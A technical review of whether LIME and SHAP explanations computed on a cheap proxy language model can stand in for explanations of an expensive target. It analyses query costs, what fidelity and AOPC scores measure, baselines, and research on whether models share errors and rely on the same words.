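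At these prices, Luna costs 1.25% as much as Astra. Assuming again that the two agree on 95% of inputs, using Luna as a proxy would cut the bill for 50 inputs from $578 to about $151, with ten inputs used for screening. For 5,000 inputs, with the maximum of 50 used for screening, the bill would fall from $57,800 to about $4,150. The fallback accounts for $2,890 of that, and the proxy for less than $700.

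The 95% is the least reliable number in this calculation because it comes from fitting results for GPT-4o and Qwen on film reviews. Liu and colleagues expect small proxies and large targets to diverge on tasks that demand heavy reasoning. The fallback would then protect the explanations but reduce the saving. At 70% agreement, the ratio could not exceed 3.3, however cheap the proxy.

### What falling prices change

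Estimates of how fast prices fall vary widely with the test and the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the cost of solving mathematics problems fell by a factor of about 3 a year on one benchmark and 24.5 on another. A second study found that token prices for a given level of performance may fall by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level.

If prices fall 10-fold a year, a $100 bill drops to $10 in twelve months, about the same saving as the best of the paid proxies achieves on film reviews. Waiting for lower prices doesn't replace the proxy, though, because these estimates track the price of a given level of performance, and an auditor has to explain a particular model. If a bank used GPT-4o to assess a loan application, a cheaper model with the same benchmark score is only another possible proxy. The most capable models have not become cheaper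 per token in the meantime, either. GPT-6.2 Astra's input price is lower than the $10 that OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Astra, but more than three times GPT-4o's.

Falling prices remove the need for a proxy when the target is a small model. Explaining Luna directly costs about $7 for 50 inputs, and saving $6 of that would not justify the work of choosing and screening a proxy. A proxy still makes sense for large audits of expensive models.

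In that case better small models should help more than cheaper ones, because disagreement limits the ratio, and a proxy that gets more questions right should agree with a strong target more often. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, a review by a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the most capable models by a year or less on several benchmarks.

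### Cheaper ways to question the target itself

An analyst can also save money by sending fewer queries to the target model. The evidence then still comes from the model being explained, so this approach would be preferable to using a proxy if it saved as much and its explanations were as good.

The least drastic way to save is to estimate the same quantity with fewer calls. AlMarri and colleagues used permutation SHAP for loan applications, and they estimate that it needs a fifth as many calls as Kernel SHAP. They state that the attributions remain faithful but do not measure whether four random orders are enough. They also calculated the fivefold saving from formulas, and the call counts for both methods are doubtful. Kernel SHAP has no fixed number of calls, since the analyst chooses the sample size. For permutation SHAP, their own description of the software suggests that each order could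 take about 42 steps, not the 22 in their formula. That would mean 840 calls per application instead of 440, and a saving of 2.6 times.

A bolder approach is to use only a few carefully chosen perturbations. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used 20 per explanation instead of the usual thousand. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept some words unchanged and replaced the others rather than deleting them, so that every copy was a fluent sentence. It tried to preserve the original label in half of the copies and change it in the other half. One call produced all 20 copies, using an average of 844 input tokens and 1,806 output tokens.

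Even if GPT-6.2 Astra wrote the copies itself, that call would cost about 8 cents. Twenty queries to Astra at the rate in the table would add 23 cents, bringing each explanation to 31 cents, compared with $11.56 with 1,000 copies. This 37-fold saving is much larger than the proxy's and doesn't require a second model that behaves like the target. The estimate applies to inputs of about a sentence, since a generator would have to write much more for a long document.

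The quality of these explanations is harder to judge. Mihaila and colleagues compared each method's ranking of words with the words that human annotators had highlighted. Their score is the chance that a highlighted word ranks above an unhighlighted one, so random ranking gets 0.5. On film reviews LIME-LLM scored 0.681 and ordinary LIME 0.510. On toxic posts the scores were 0.627 and 0.336, and on ungrammatical sentences 0.598 and 0.255. Ordinary LIME did much worse than chance on the last two, so beating it there is weak evidence of quality. On a second measure, which penalises a method more for including irrelevant words, LIME-LLM scored 0.425 on film reviews, lower than a version of SHAP, which scored 0.455.

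Human highlights are also the wrong standard for an audit. An accurate explanation of the newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting" would point to that word, which no annotator would highlight, so the explanation would score badly. LIME-LLM may even steer explanations towards what people expect, because it favours masking words already presumed important, such as strong sentiment words. The test used BERT, a small open model, and covered 150 inputs, all of which BERT had labelled correctly. The 20-query saving is real, but its effect on fidelity to a large hosted model is unknown.

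Another option is to generate many explanations once and train a small network on them to produce the rest. In *PFLex*, Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva trained one on LIME explanations of BERT's classifications of emotion in tweets. For a 30-word sentence, the network needed 2.72 billion arithmetic operations, roughly 4,000 times fewer than LIME's 11,147 billion. Running time fell less, from about 41 seconds to half a second.

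A deletion test showed the loss. BERT classified 93% of the tweets correctly. Its accuracy fell to 19.8% when the word LIME ranked highest was removed, but only to 34.2% when PFLex's top word was removed, so PFLex was worse at finding the word that mattered most. PFLex's scores were over 90% similar to LIME's for the top 10% of words, but only about 60% similar over all words.

PFLex can't explain a closed model in its current form, because it uses the model's internal embeddings of each word. A version that worked from text alone would still need training data. PFLex was trained on about 6,000 sentences, and explaining that many inputs directly would cost $12,000, at $2 each for GPT-4o. That would pay off only for someone who planned to explain many thousands more inputs of the same kind before the provider replaced the model.

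All of these methods give each word a single number, so they all have trouble with "not bad", where the effect depends on the combination. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) looks for such combinations. Its proxy is a set of decision trees fitted to the target's answers, not a second language model. When a combination of words has a large effect, its smaller parts usually do too, and decision trees are good at finding such patterns. An earlier method, SPEX, needed about 20,000 queries for an input of 100 parts, and ProxySPEX matched its accuracy with about a tenth of the queries.

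ProxySPEX predicted the models' outputs 15% to 25% better than a linear formula fitted to the same queries, and the gap widened as the number of queries rose. But it saves queries only in comparison with SPEX. For an input of 100 parts, the tested settings correspond to between about 1,300 and 5,300 queries, more than the thousand that Liu and colleagues send. The experiments used small open models, for which the extra queries cost little. On GPT-6.2 Astra, one explanation at these settings would cost between $15 and $61.

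## What ninety per cent fidelity measures

A fidelity of 90% means that the surrogate, the short formula behind an explanation, correctly guesses the target's answer on nine out of ten perturbed copies of an input. Liu and colleagues define it as an average:

fidelity(x) = E over z ~ D(x) of L( f(z), g(z) )

Here f is the target, g is the surrogate and D(x) is the distribution from which the analyst draws copies z of the input x. L scores a single comparison between f and g. Liu and colleagues use accuracy, so L is 1 if they give the same label and 0 if they don't. If L is a squared difference instead, the formula measures infidelity, so a lower score is better. For a proxy explanation, the analyst fits g to the proxy's answers but still compares g's answers with the target's.

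The review "not bad" shows how fidelity is calculated. If LIME weights all the copies equally, its surrogate predicts a probability of "positive" of 0.6 for "not", 0.3 for "bad" and 0.6 for "not bad". The target's probabilities are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.8. The surrogate gets the label right for "bad" and "not bad" but wrong for "not", so its fidelity is two-thirds. The empty text is left out because the target gives it a probability of exactly 0.5. Accuracy doesn't measure how close the probabilities are. All three predictions are off by 0.2, but two count as completely right and one as completely wrong.

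High fidelity shows that a simple formula predicts the model's answers near one input. Fidelity compares only outputs, and many different internal processes could produce the same outputs. A lookup table that stored the target's answers to all 1,000 copies would get the same explanation with the same fidelity, although it does nothing like reading a review. Liu and colleagues write that high fidelity indicates that an explanation captures how the model arrives at its predictions, which is a stronger claim than a comparison of outputs supports. Mumuni and Mumuni warn that explanations made after a model's training may not follow the true rationale of its predictions.

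### The experiment

Liu and colleagues tested 12 models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3, seven Qwen 2.5 models and two Llama 3.1 models. They treated the five that fit on a consumer graphics card as possible proxies and the other seven as targets. They also scored each model's explanations against every other model's answers, which shows how well explanations transfer in both directions.

The three main tasks used 2,210 sentences from film reviews, 1,321 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 200 factual questions from Natural Questions, with 1,000 perturbed copies of each. Liu and colleagues then repeated the comparison on three more datasets: whole film reviews, fake news and another set of factual questions. The table gives the fidelity of LIME explanations to GPT-4o, with Qwen 2.5 7B as the proxy. The last column is the proxy explanation's error rate divided by the direct explanation's.

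| Task | Proxy | Direct | Proxy as share of direct | Ratio of wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 89.6% | 91.7% | 98% | 1.3 |
| MMLU | 80.8% | 88.0% | 92% | 1.6 |
| Natural Questions | 89.4% | 97.7% | 92% | 4.6 |
| Whole film reviews | 70.9% | 78.4% | 90% | 1.3 |
| Fake news | 78.3% | 84.0% | 93% | 1.4 |
| Web Questions | 84.3% | 90.1% | 94% | 1.6 |

The "over 90% fidelity" reported in the paper's abstract is the proxy's fidelity as a percentage of the direct explanation's fidelity. The 0.9 threshold in the screening refers to the same ratio. The figure is easy to misread because the proxy's own fidelity is below 90% on all six tasks.

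A relative score can make a large increase in errors look small. On Natural Questions, the direct explanations mispredict GPT-4o on 2.3% of the copies and the proxy explanations on 10.6%, more than four times as many. The relative score is still 92%, the same as on MMLU, where the proxy error rate is only 1.6 times the direct one. On whole film reviews, the proxy explanations are wrong on 29% of the copies but still meet the 90% threshold, largely because the direct explanations are wrong on 22%.

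Two explanations can have a relative score of 98% and still make different predictions on more than 2% of the copies. On film-review sentences, one is wrong on 10.4% of the copies and the other on 8.3%, so they disagree on almost 19% if they are wrong on different copies. They can also name different words as important even when their predictions match.

The Natural Questions figures are the hardest to interpret. In this task f(z) is a similarity score between two replies, not a label, so measuring accuracy requires a rule for when a predicted score counts as correct. Liu and colleagues report accuracy without giving such a rule.

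The result may be slightly unfair to the proxy. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they test a direct explanation on the same copies they fitted it to. If they do, its score will be a little too high, because its formula, unlike the proxy's, was fitted to the target's answers it is tested on.

### Chemistry and world history

Averages also conceal differences between subjects, most clearly in high-school chemistry. The proxy appears to reach 91% of direct fidelity there, just above the 90% bar, but that figure divides the proxy's 73.4% on same-answer questions by the direct explanations' 80.4% on all questions. The questions on which the models disagree may well be harder to explain, in which case direct explanations would score higher on the same-answer questions. If they score above 81.6%, only 1.2 points more than their reported average, the proxy falls below the bar. The 95% confidence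 interval for the proxy's score extends more than four points either side. The only like-for-like comparison available covers all the questions, where the proxy's 58.6% is 73% of direct fidelity.

The Kernel SHAP results show how comparing scores from different sets of questions can mislead. In chemistry, the proxy explanation scores 72.6% on the same-answer questions, while the direct explanation scores 71.4% on all questions. An explanation of another model therefore appears to predict GPT-4o better than an explanation of GPT-4o itself. The difference is well within the margin of error, but even a larger one would have to be checked by scoring both explanations on the same questions.

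The MMLU average has the same problem. The proxy's 80.8% covers only questions where the two models give the same answer, while the 88.0% for direct explanations covers all questions. Across all questions, the proxy averages 75.3%, or 86% of direct fidelity. The method uses direct explanations where the models disagree, so the 75.3% describes the proxy without that safeguard.

Scores for direct explanations also vary by subject. With LIME, explanations of GPT-4o score at least seven points lower in chemistry and computer science than in microeconomics, psychology and world history. Liu and colleagues describe this as a contrast between the natural and social sciences. They suggest that science questions often require exact calculation, so small differences in ability make models behave differently near the same input. In their view, social science questions depend more on general reading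 comprehension, where models tend to behave alike.

This could explain why one model's explanation fails to predict another, but not why direct explanations do worse in science, since those involve only one model. The computer science results are also evidence against it. On all questions, the proxy reaches 92% of direct fidelity in computer science, compared with 88% in psychology and microeconomics and 85% in world history. If differences between the models were the main problem in technical subjects, computer science should have one of the lowest shares, but it has the highest. In the preprint of the paper, Liu and colleagues give nearly the opposite explanation, that social science questions often have more diverse and complex answer options, which lead to differences in performance between models.

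A simpler possibility is that the subjects differ in how easily removing words from a question changes the target model's answer. A world history question usually comes with a long passage, and the model can choose the same option even when many of the words are missing, while a chemistry question may depend on one number. If the model rarely changes its answer, almost any formula will predict that answer well.

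*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for looking at the questions before the models. The researchers tested LIME, Kernel SHAP and a method that removes one feature at a time on 32 tabular datasets. They found that the quality of explanations depended mainly on the complexity of the dataset and the distribution of its features, and did not always rise with the accuracy of the models' predictions. Their models were much simpler than language models, so the same pattern may not hold for MMLU.

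Fidelity also depends on the explanation method. GPT-4o's direct score in world history falls from 96.8% with LIME to 80.0% with Kernel SHAP on the same questions. The two methods differ in how they draw their copies and fit their formulas, so an auditor can't compare a LIME score from one study with a Kernel SHAP score from another.

### The score of an empty explanation

Suppose a surrogate gives every word a coefficient of zero and always predicts the target's original answer. It explains nothing, but its fidelity can still be high, because it equals the share of copies on which the target keeps that answer. If GPT-4o keeps its answer on 80% of the copies, this empty explanation scores 80%, and a real explanation that scores 85% is only five points better.

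Liu and colleagues report no such baseline for fidelity, although they do compare their explanations with random deletion when using them to shorten prompts. Their preprint does allow a rough estimate for film-review sentences. Explanations from the half-billion-weight Qwen model predict GPT-4o's label 26.4% of the time. Since there are only two labels, reversing every prediction would give the right label 73.6% of the time. The small model seems to give nearly every text the same label, so reversing its predictions is roughly the same as always guessing the other label.

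A guess that ignores the sentence therefore scores about 74%. Choosing the best constant label separately for each sentence would score at least that much.

The proxy looks worse when fidelity is measured as improvement over guessing. On all the film-review sentences, including those where the models disagree, the Qwen 2.5 7B explanations score 89.3% and the direct ones 91.7%, so by the usual measure the proxy has 97% of direct fidelity. Guessing scores 73.6%. The proxy improves on that by 15.7 points and the direct explanations by 18.1, so the proxy achieves about 87% of the direct improvement. It would narrowly fail if the 90% threshold were applied to improvement instead.

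The effect is larger for GPT-4o mini. The half-billion-weight model's explanations predict GPT-4o mini's label 12.7% of the time, so the reversed guess scores 87.3%. The Qwen 2.5 7B explanations score 86.9%, slightly less than that guess, which uses no information about the words. They would still pass the ordinary fidelity test unless direct explanations scored above 96.6%. Of the five cheap models, only Qwen 2.5 3B beats the guess, with 90.6%.

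The same effect seems to appear on MMLU. In chemistry with LIME, explanations from the half-billion-weight Qwen predict GPT-4o's answer 49.5% of the time on all questions. Where the two models agree, the figure is 69.4%, four points below Qwen 2.5 7B. With Kernel SHAP, the small model scores 73.4% on the questions where it agrees with GPT-4o, slightly more than the 7B model scores on the questions where it agrees. The confidence intervals are wide, and each model agrees with GPT-4o on a different set of questions. Still, similar results from such different models would make sense if much of the fidelity came from starting with GPT-4o's answer and predicting that it won't change.

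If so, the check on each input raises fidelity partly by excluding questions on which the two models choose different options. On those questions, the proxy's surrogate tends to predict the wrong letter for most of the copies. Excluding them removes that error even if the proxy's explanation doesn't help identify which words matter.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) addresses this problem in a related setting, where language models predict their own behaviour, such as whether a change to a prompt will alter their answer. A model whose answers change in only 5% of cases can score 0.95 by always predicting no change. The paper therefore subtracts the score of a dummy predictor that uses only the overall frequency of each outcome, and calls the difference skill. Skill is zero when the model predicts as well as the dummy and negative when it predicts worse.

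Skill is a fairer measure of an explanation because it gives no credit for the stability of the target's answers, which can differ greatly between subjects. It also makes a failure like the one with GPT-4o mini visible. Tests of written explanations use a similar correction, called simulatability gain.

The explanations' usefulness could depend heavily on how often GPT-4o keeps its original answer on the world history copies. If it did so on 90% of them, an auditor who always predicted the original answer would be right 90% of the time. The direct explanation's 96.8% would beat that by about seven points. The proxy's 85.2% on same-answer questions would fall about five points short, so the auditor would predict GPT-4o better by ignoring the proxy's explanation. If GPT-4o kept its answer on only 50% of the copies, both explanations would be valuable.

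Anyone can find the true figure without new queries by using the outputs stored in XLLM-Bench to count how often each target kept its original answer. Until someone does, the published fidelity scores show how often the explanations predict GPT-4o correctly, but not how much of that success comes from the explanations.

### Deleting the most important words first

Another way to test an explanation is to remove the words it ranks highest and see how much the target's output changes. The usual score is AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve. For an input x with N parts,

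AOPC = (1/N) · Σ [ f(x) − f(x without its i highest-ranked parts) ]

where the sum runs over i from 1 to N. The value of f is typically the probability of the original answer. If the ranking is good, the probability falls early and stays low, so the average drop is large. This version of the test is also called comprehensiveness. Removing the lowest-ranked words first gives a companion score, sufficiency, for which a smaller drop is better.

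In the "not bad" example, the full phrase has a probability of 0.8. Removing "not" first leaves "bad", with a probability of 0.1, and removing both words leaves 0.5. The drops are 0.7 and 0.3, which average to an AOPC of 0.5. Removing "bad" first gives drops of 0.4 and 0.3, for an AOPC of 0.35. The explanation that ranks "not" first therefore gets the better score.

AOPC measures the size of the change in probability, so unlike accuracy it needs no rule for when a prediction counts as correct. This makes it suitable for free text, where f can be the similarity to the original reply. But AOPC uses only the explanation's ranking of the words and ignores their coefficients. An explanation that gives two words coefficients of 0.3 and 0 gets the same score as one that gives them 0.3 and 0.29.

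A proxy explanation can score higher than the direct explanation on a deletion test, which seems impossible if the direct explanation is the standard the proxy is meant to match.

LIME and Kernel SHAP estimate each word's contribution across many copies of the text with different words removed, rather than finding the order of deletion that lowers the target's output fastest. Consider the review "funny, not bad" and a simplified model that starts at a probability of 0.2, adds 0.3 if "funny" is present and adds 0.4 only if "not" and "bad" are both present. The model gives the full review 0.9. The Shapley values are 0.3 for "funny" and 0.2 each for "not" and "bad", which split the 0.4 equally.

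| Order of deletion | Drop after one word | After two | After three | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "funny", "not", "bad" | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| "not", "funny", "bad" | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| "not", "bad", "funny" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.50 |

The direct explanation produces the first order. A proxy that happened to rank "not" above "funny" would produce the second and score 6% higher, even though it would describe the target's Shapley values less accurately. Random variation in the sampled copies can have the same effect, by making the direct explanation's ranking worse or by giving the proxy one that happens to score higher. A proxy can therefore score above the direct explanation on this deletion test, but the higher score is not evidence that it has explained the target better than the target's own answers do.

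The real limits of an AOPC score depend on the model, which is the main criticism in *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024). The paper gives the example of two linear models with four inputs. One has coefficients of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Both output 1 when every input is present, and in both cases the coefficients are a perfect explanation. But the first gets an AOPC of 0.75 and the second 0.90, because the second relies more on one input and its output falls faster as inputs are removed.

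Edin and colleagues found similar differences in real language models. On the same dataset, the highest achievable AOPC score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 could be nearly perfect for the first model but rather poor for the second. They identified eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared AOPC scores across models without allowing for these different maximums.

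Comparing a proxy explanation with a direct one is safer, because the analyst deletes words from the same inputs and measures the same target's output in both cases, so the limits are identical. The limits still matter for interpreting the size of a difference. In the "funny, not bad" example, the best order scores only 20% more than the worst, so a gain of 6% covers about a third of the possible range. For a model with wider limits, the same gain might be negligible. Comparing such percentages between GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 would bring back the problem Edin and colleagues describe.

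Their remedy is to rescale each score:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

The direct explanation of "funny, not bad" would then score 0.67, and the luckier order would score 1. Finding the exact limits means trying every order of deletion, and 20 words have more than two quintillion orders. Edin and colleagues therefore also propose a beam search, which builds the order one word at a time and keeps only the most promising candidates. With five candidates, the setting they used on most of their datasets, finding both limits for a 20-word sentence takes up to about 1,900 queries. On a hosted model, that would cost nearly twice as much as the direct explanation the proxy was supposed to replace, so the search is practical only for a small test sample.

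### Damaged text

Fidelity and AOPC both depend on how the target responds to text with missing words. LIME chooses at random how many words to remove, so the copies it makes lack about half their words on average. A copy might read "film the not which of", and a model's label for such a string may reveal more about how it handles nonsense than about why it labelled the original review positive. Mihaila and colleagues similarly say that many methods derived from LIME still produce implausible text, particularly when the input is long or its meaning depends on how the parts combine.

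When deleting words changes the target model's output, it is hard to tell why. The model may have lost information it was using, or the sentence may have stopped making sense. A ranking can therefore score well if it puts words that hold the sentence together near the top, whether or not they carry the information behind the answer.

Replacing words with a neutral marker doesn't fully solve the problem. Edin and colleagues used the mask token, a placeholder used in training models such as BERT. GPT-2 has no such token, so they used its end-of-text marker instead. An analyst who inserts a marker into a prompt for a hosted chat model can't assume the model will treat it as a gap.

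Damaged text could raise or lower a proxy's measured fidelity to its target. The two models might give nonsense the same default label, which would raise fidelity without showing that they label normal sentences the same way. They might also have different defaults, which would lower fidelity even if they agreed on every sentence a person would write. On film reviews, the half-billion-weight Qwen and GPT-4o mini appear to be an extreme case of different defaults.

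An analyst can choose D(x) to suit the question. An auditor who wants to know whether an applicant's name affects a loan decision should measure the proxy's fidelity on complete copies of the application with other names and other realistic changes. A score of 90% on applications with half their words missing doesn't show how well the explanation would predict the target's decision when only the name changes.

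## Whether models that answer alike decide alike

Proxy explanations depend on what Liu and colleagues call homogeneity, the tendency of different language models to behave similarly on similar inputs. They infer from this that a small model may have "similar local decision boundaries" to a large one, so that the same small changes to an input would switch both models' answers. The research they cite mostly concerns similarities in what models write, such as their replies to open-ended requests. Models that write the same thing could still differ in which parts of the input led them to it, and an explanation has to identify those parts.

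The premise combines three claims. The first is that the two models give the same answer to the original input, and the second is that they also agree on altered copies of it. The third and most demanding is that they rely on the same parts of the input, so that each word contributes about as much to one model's output as to the other's.

The review "not bad" shows how each of these can hold without the next. Model A below is the target from the earlier example, and B and C are possible proxies.

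| Words kept | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| "bad" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| "not bad" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value of "not" | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of "bad" | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Model B gives the full review the same probability of "positive" as A, so it passes the same-answer check. But "not" has no effect on B's output. Adding "bad" raises that output by 0.3 whether or not "not" is there, so the effect is attributed entirely to "bad", whereas in A it is attributed entirely to "not". An analyst who used B as the proxy would report the wrong word, although a single query on "bad" alone would reveal the difference.

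Model C is harder to detect because comparing labels cannot distinguish it from A. The two models give every copy the same label and are both exactly undecided on the empty text, but C's credit also goes to the wrong word. If the analyst had only labels, LIME and Kernel SHAP would explain the two models identically, because both methods use only the answers to the copies.

Matching probabilities do guarantee matching attributions. If two models' probabilities never differ by more than ε on any altered copy of the input, no word's Shapley value can differ by more than 2ε. The value is an average of differences between two outputs, and each output can be off by at most ε. So if the proxy stays within two percentage points of the target on every copy, each word's value is within four points of the target's. The main thing to find out is therefore how closely real models match on altered inputs.

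### How alike the answers are

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so their mistakes are better evidence of similarity. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from another, Helm. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on Helm, compared with 13% and 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random.

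Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two students who had never met would also tend to choose the same wrong answers.

More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This gives only limited support for using cheap proxies, which are usually much less accurate than their targets. Kim and colleagues' regression on the Helm data predicts that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, would agree on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. If one were instead one standard deviation below average, the figure would be about 58%.

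Three studies from November 2026 also found shared errors. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared models that label documents for researchers. In one task, pairs of models shared an average of 52% of their errors, when about 13% would be expected if the errors were unrelated.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models to estimate quantities and collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. After that trend was removed, different models' errors still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69 across questions. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families. The cause is unknown. The models may have learned from similar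 text, or the questions may be misleading, but errors in the answer key contributed little.

The third study, by Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge whether claims were true. Their formula for the share of false claims that both models accept helps to show how much likeness a correlation represents:

shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

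Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which averaged 0.25 for the models' text answers. If each model wrongly accepts 20% of false claims, both will accept 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 8% of them, twice as many as if their errors were independent. This is a serious problem for anyone using one model to check another. But the proxy would still reject 60% of the false claims that the target wrongly accepts, so the same correlation can be too low for a proxy that is meant to reproduce the target's mistakes.

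All this evidence concerns answers to unaltered inputs, but Liu and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of agreement on altered ones. On altered copies of film-review sentences, the surrogate fitted to Qwen 2.5 7B mispredicts Qwen's own label 8.7% of the time and GPT-4o's 10.4% of the time. If both figures come from the same copies, the two models differ on at least 1.7% and at most 19.1% of them, so they agree on between 81% and 98%. The top of that range would be excellent, but the bottom would be only slightly better than the roughly 74% that a constant label achieves.

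### Training data and model size

Small and large models might behave alike because training data affects them in similar ways. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of 40 million to 760 million weights on ten datasets. They then measured each model's loss on six tests; a lower loss means the model predicts text better. The datasets that helped a 57-million-weight model generally also helped the largest one, although the small model used only 1/175 of the computing power. On some tests this was true even when the small model's answers were no better than guesses.

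The link was weaker on two tests of factual question answering, SQuAD and TriviaQA, particularly for the smallest models. It also varied from question to question. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, the two sizes responded similarly on the great majority of examples, but matched less well on SQuAD.

Khaddaj and colleagues also estimated which training images helped or hurt an image classifier's predictions. Estimates from a network a thousand times smaller than the target predicted the target's behaviour nearly as well as estimates from the target itself, with scores of 0.19 and 0.21. This resembles a proxy explanation, except that the parts receiving credit are training examples instead of words in an input. (Both scores are low, so neither set of estimates was very accurate.)

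These experiments explain how similarity could arise, but they don't show that it extends to GPT-4o and Qwen. Khaddaj's small and large models learned from the same datasets, while OpenAI and Alibaba chose their training data separately. Khaddaj's largest language model was also smaller than all but one of the Qwen models that Liu and colleagues tested.

Small models can also be poor guides to larger ones on reasoning tasks. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) tracked a model with a billion parameters during training. Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was erratic and tended to fall, while larger models trained on the same data steadily improved. The small model predicted the larger models' performance well when Koh and colleagues instead measured the probability it gave to a stronger model's written reasoning, with extra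 weight on the most important steps.

A small model's probabilities can resemble a large model's behaviour even when its answers don't. An analyst who can get probabilities from both models should compare those as well as the answers.

### Evidence that models rely on the same words

*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that models rely on the same parts of a text. It used gradients to estimate how sensitive the predictions of 16 open models were to each token in a document, producing an influence map for each model and document. Two models' maps of the same document had an average rank correlation of 0.63. One model's map had a correlation of 0.77 with the average of the other models' maps of the same document, but only 0.03 with the average for a different document, so the similarity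 was specific to the text.

They also proved that, under certain conditions, models that give similar answers rely on their input in similar ways. Suppose that two models' scores for the next token differ by at most δ, even when any one input token shifts slightly. If the models also respond smoothly to such shifts, and meet two conditions on how their predictions depend on earlier tokens, their influence maps must be close. The distance between the maps approaches zero as δ and the models' curvature approach zero. Consistent with this, among 26 pairs of models that split text into the same tokens, those with more similar scores had more similar maps.

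The theorem needs smoothness because it concerns very small changes. The 2ε bound for Shapley values doesn't need smoothness, because Shapley values compare the outputs with whole words present or absent. But both results require the models to match on altered inputs, and agreement on the original input can't establish that.

An influence map covers every prediction in a document, while an auditor usually wants to explain one verdict. Some of the similarity between models' maps may also come from general features of the text. Maiorca and colleagues could partly predict the average pattern of a related measure, the attention models give each word, from features such as grammar and word frequency (a correlation of 0.52). Two models could both give nouns more weight than words like "the" and still differ on which noun determines the verdict.

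Models also agreed less on that attention measure when the text was damaged. Within one family, agreement fell from 0.83 on real text to 0.72 when the words were shuffled. LIME and Kernel SHAP rely on text with missing words, where models may likewise be less alike than on ordinary sentences.

### Evidence that they rely on different words

Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025), in *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, tested attributions directly. They further trained the versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights on two tasks. One was to judge whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The other was to judge whether two questions have the same meaning. The smallest model got 85% of the sentence pairs right and the largest 91%, so on accuracy alone the smallest might seem a reasonable replacement for the largest.

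For each input, the researchers used LIME and SHAP to find the three most influential words for each model. They then compared the sets with the Jaccard coefficient, the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

With three words in each set, J is 0 if the sets share no words, 0.2 if they share one, 0.5 if they share two and 1 if they share all three. The table gives the averages.

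| Models compared | Sentence pairs, LIME | Sentence pairs, SHAP | Question pairs, LIME | Question pairs, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B and 13B | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 70B and 7B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 13B and 7B | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The LIME scores are about what two models would get if they shared one word in three. If each model's three words were chosen at random from 25, roughly the average input length in tokens, the score would be 0.075. The models therefore agree more than they would by chance, but far too little for one model's list to replace another's. In one example, all three models correctly labelled a pair of sentences about a long jumper "neutral", but LIME highlighted different words for each model.

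Rai and colleagues conclude that the models base their predictions on different features. The LIME scores alone don't prove this, because LIME draws its copies at random and can highlight different words on two runs with the same model. Interpreting an overlap of 0.2 between models requires knowing the overlap between two such runs. If that were 0.25, the models would be nearly as alike as the method could show, but if it were 0.9, they would be very different.

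The study does not report this ceiling. The researchers repeated the tests three times and found almost no variation in the average scores, but an average over many inputs can be stable even if the highlighted words change for every input.

The choice of method matters, since SHAP finds almost three times as much overlap as LIME between the 70B and 13B models on the same sentence pairs. But noise is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement between models. LIME gave overlaps of 0.44 to 0.56 between BERT models of different sizes, so it can find substantial agreement. SHAP also found much less overlap between the 70B and 7B models than between the 70B and 13B, even though noise in the 70B model's explanations affects both comparisons.

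Leaving out the inputs on which the models gave different answers couldn't raise the LIME scores much. The averages appear to include these inputs, though a proxy user would pay for a direct explanation of them. The 70B and 7B models get 8.9% and 14.5% of the sentence pairs wrong, so they disagree on at most 23.4%. Even if their explanations shared no words on any of those pairs, the average for the rest would be only 0.25.

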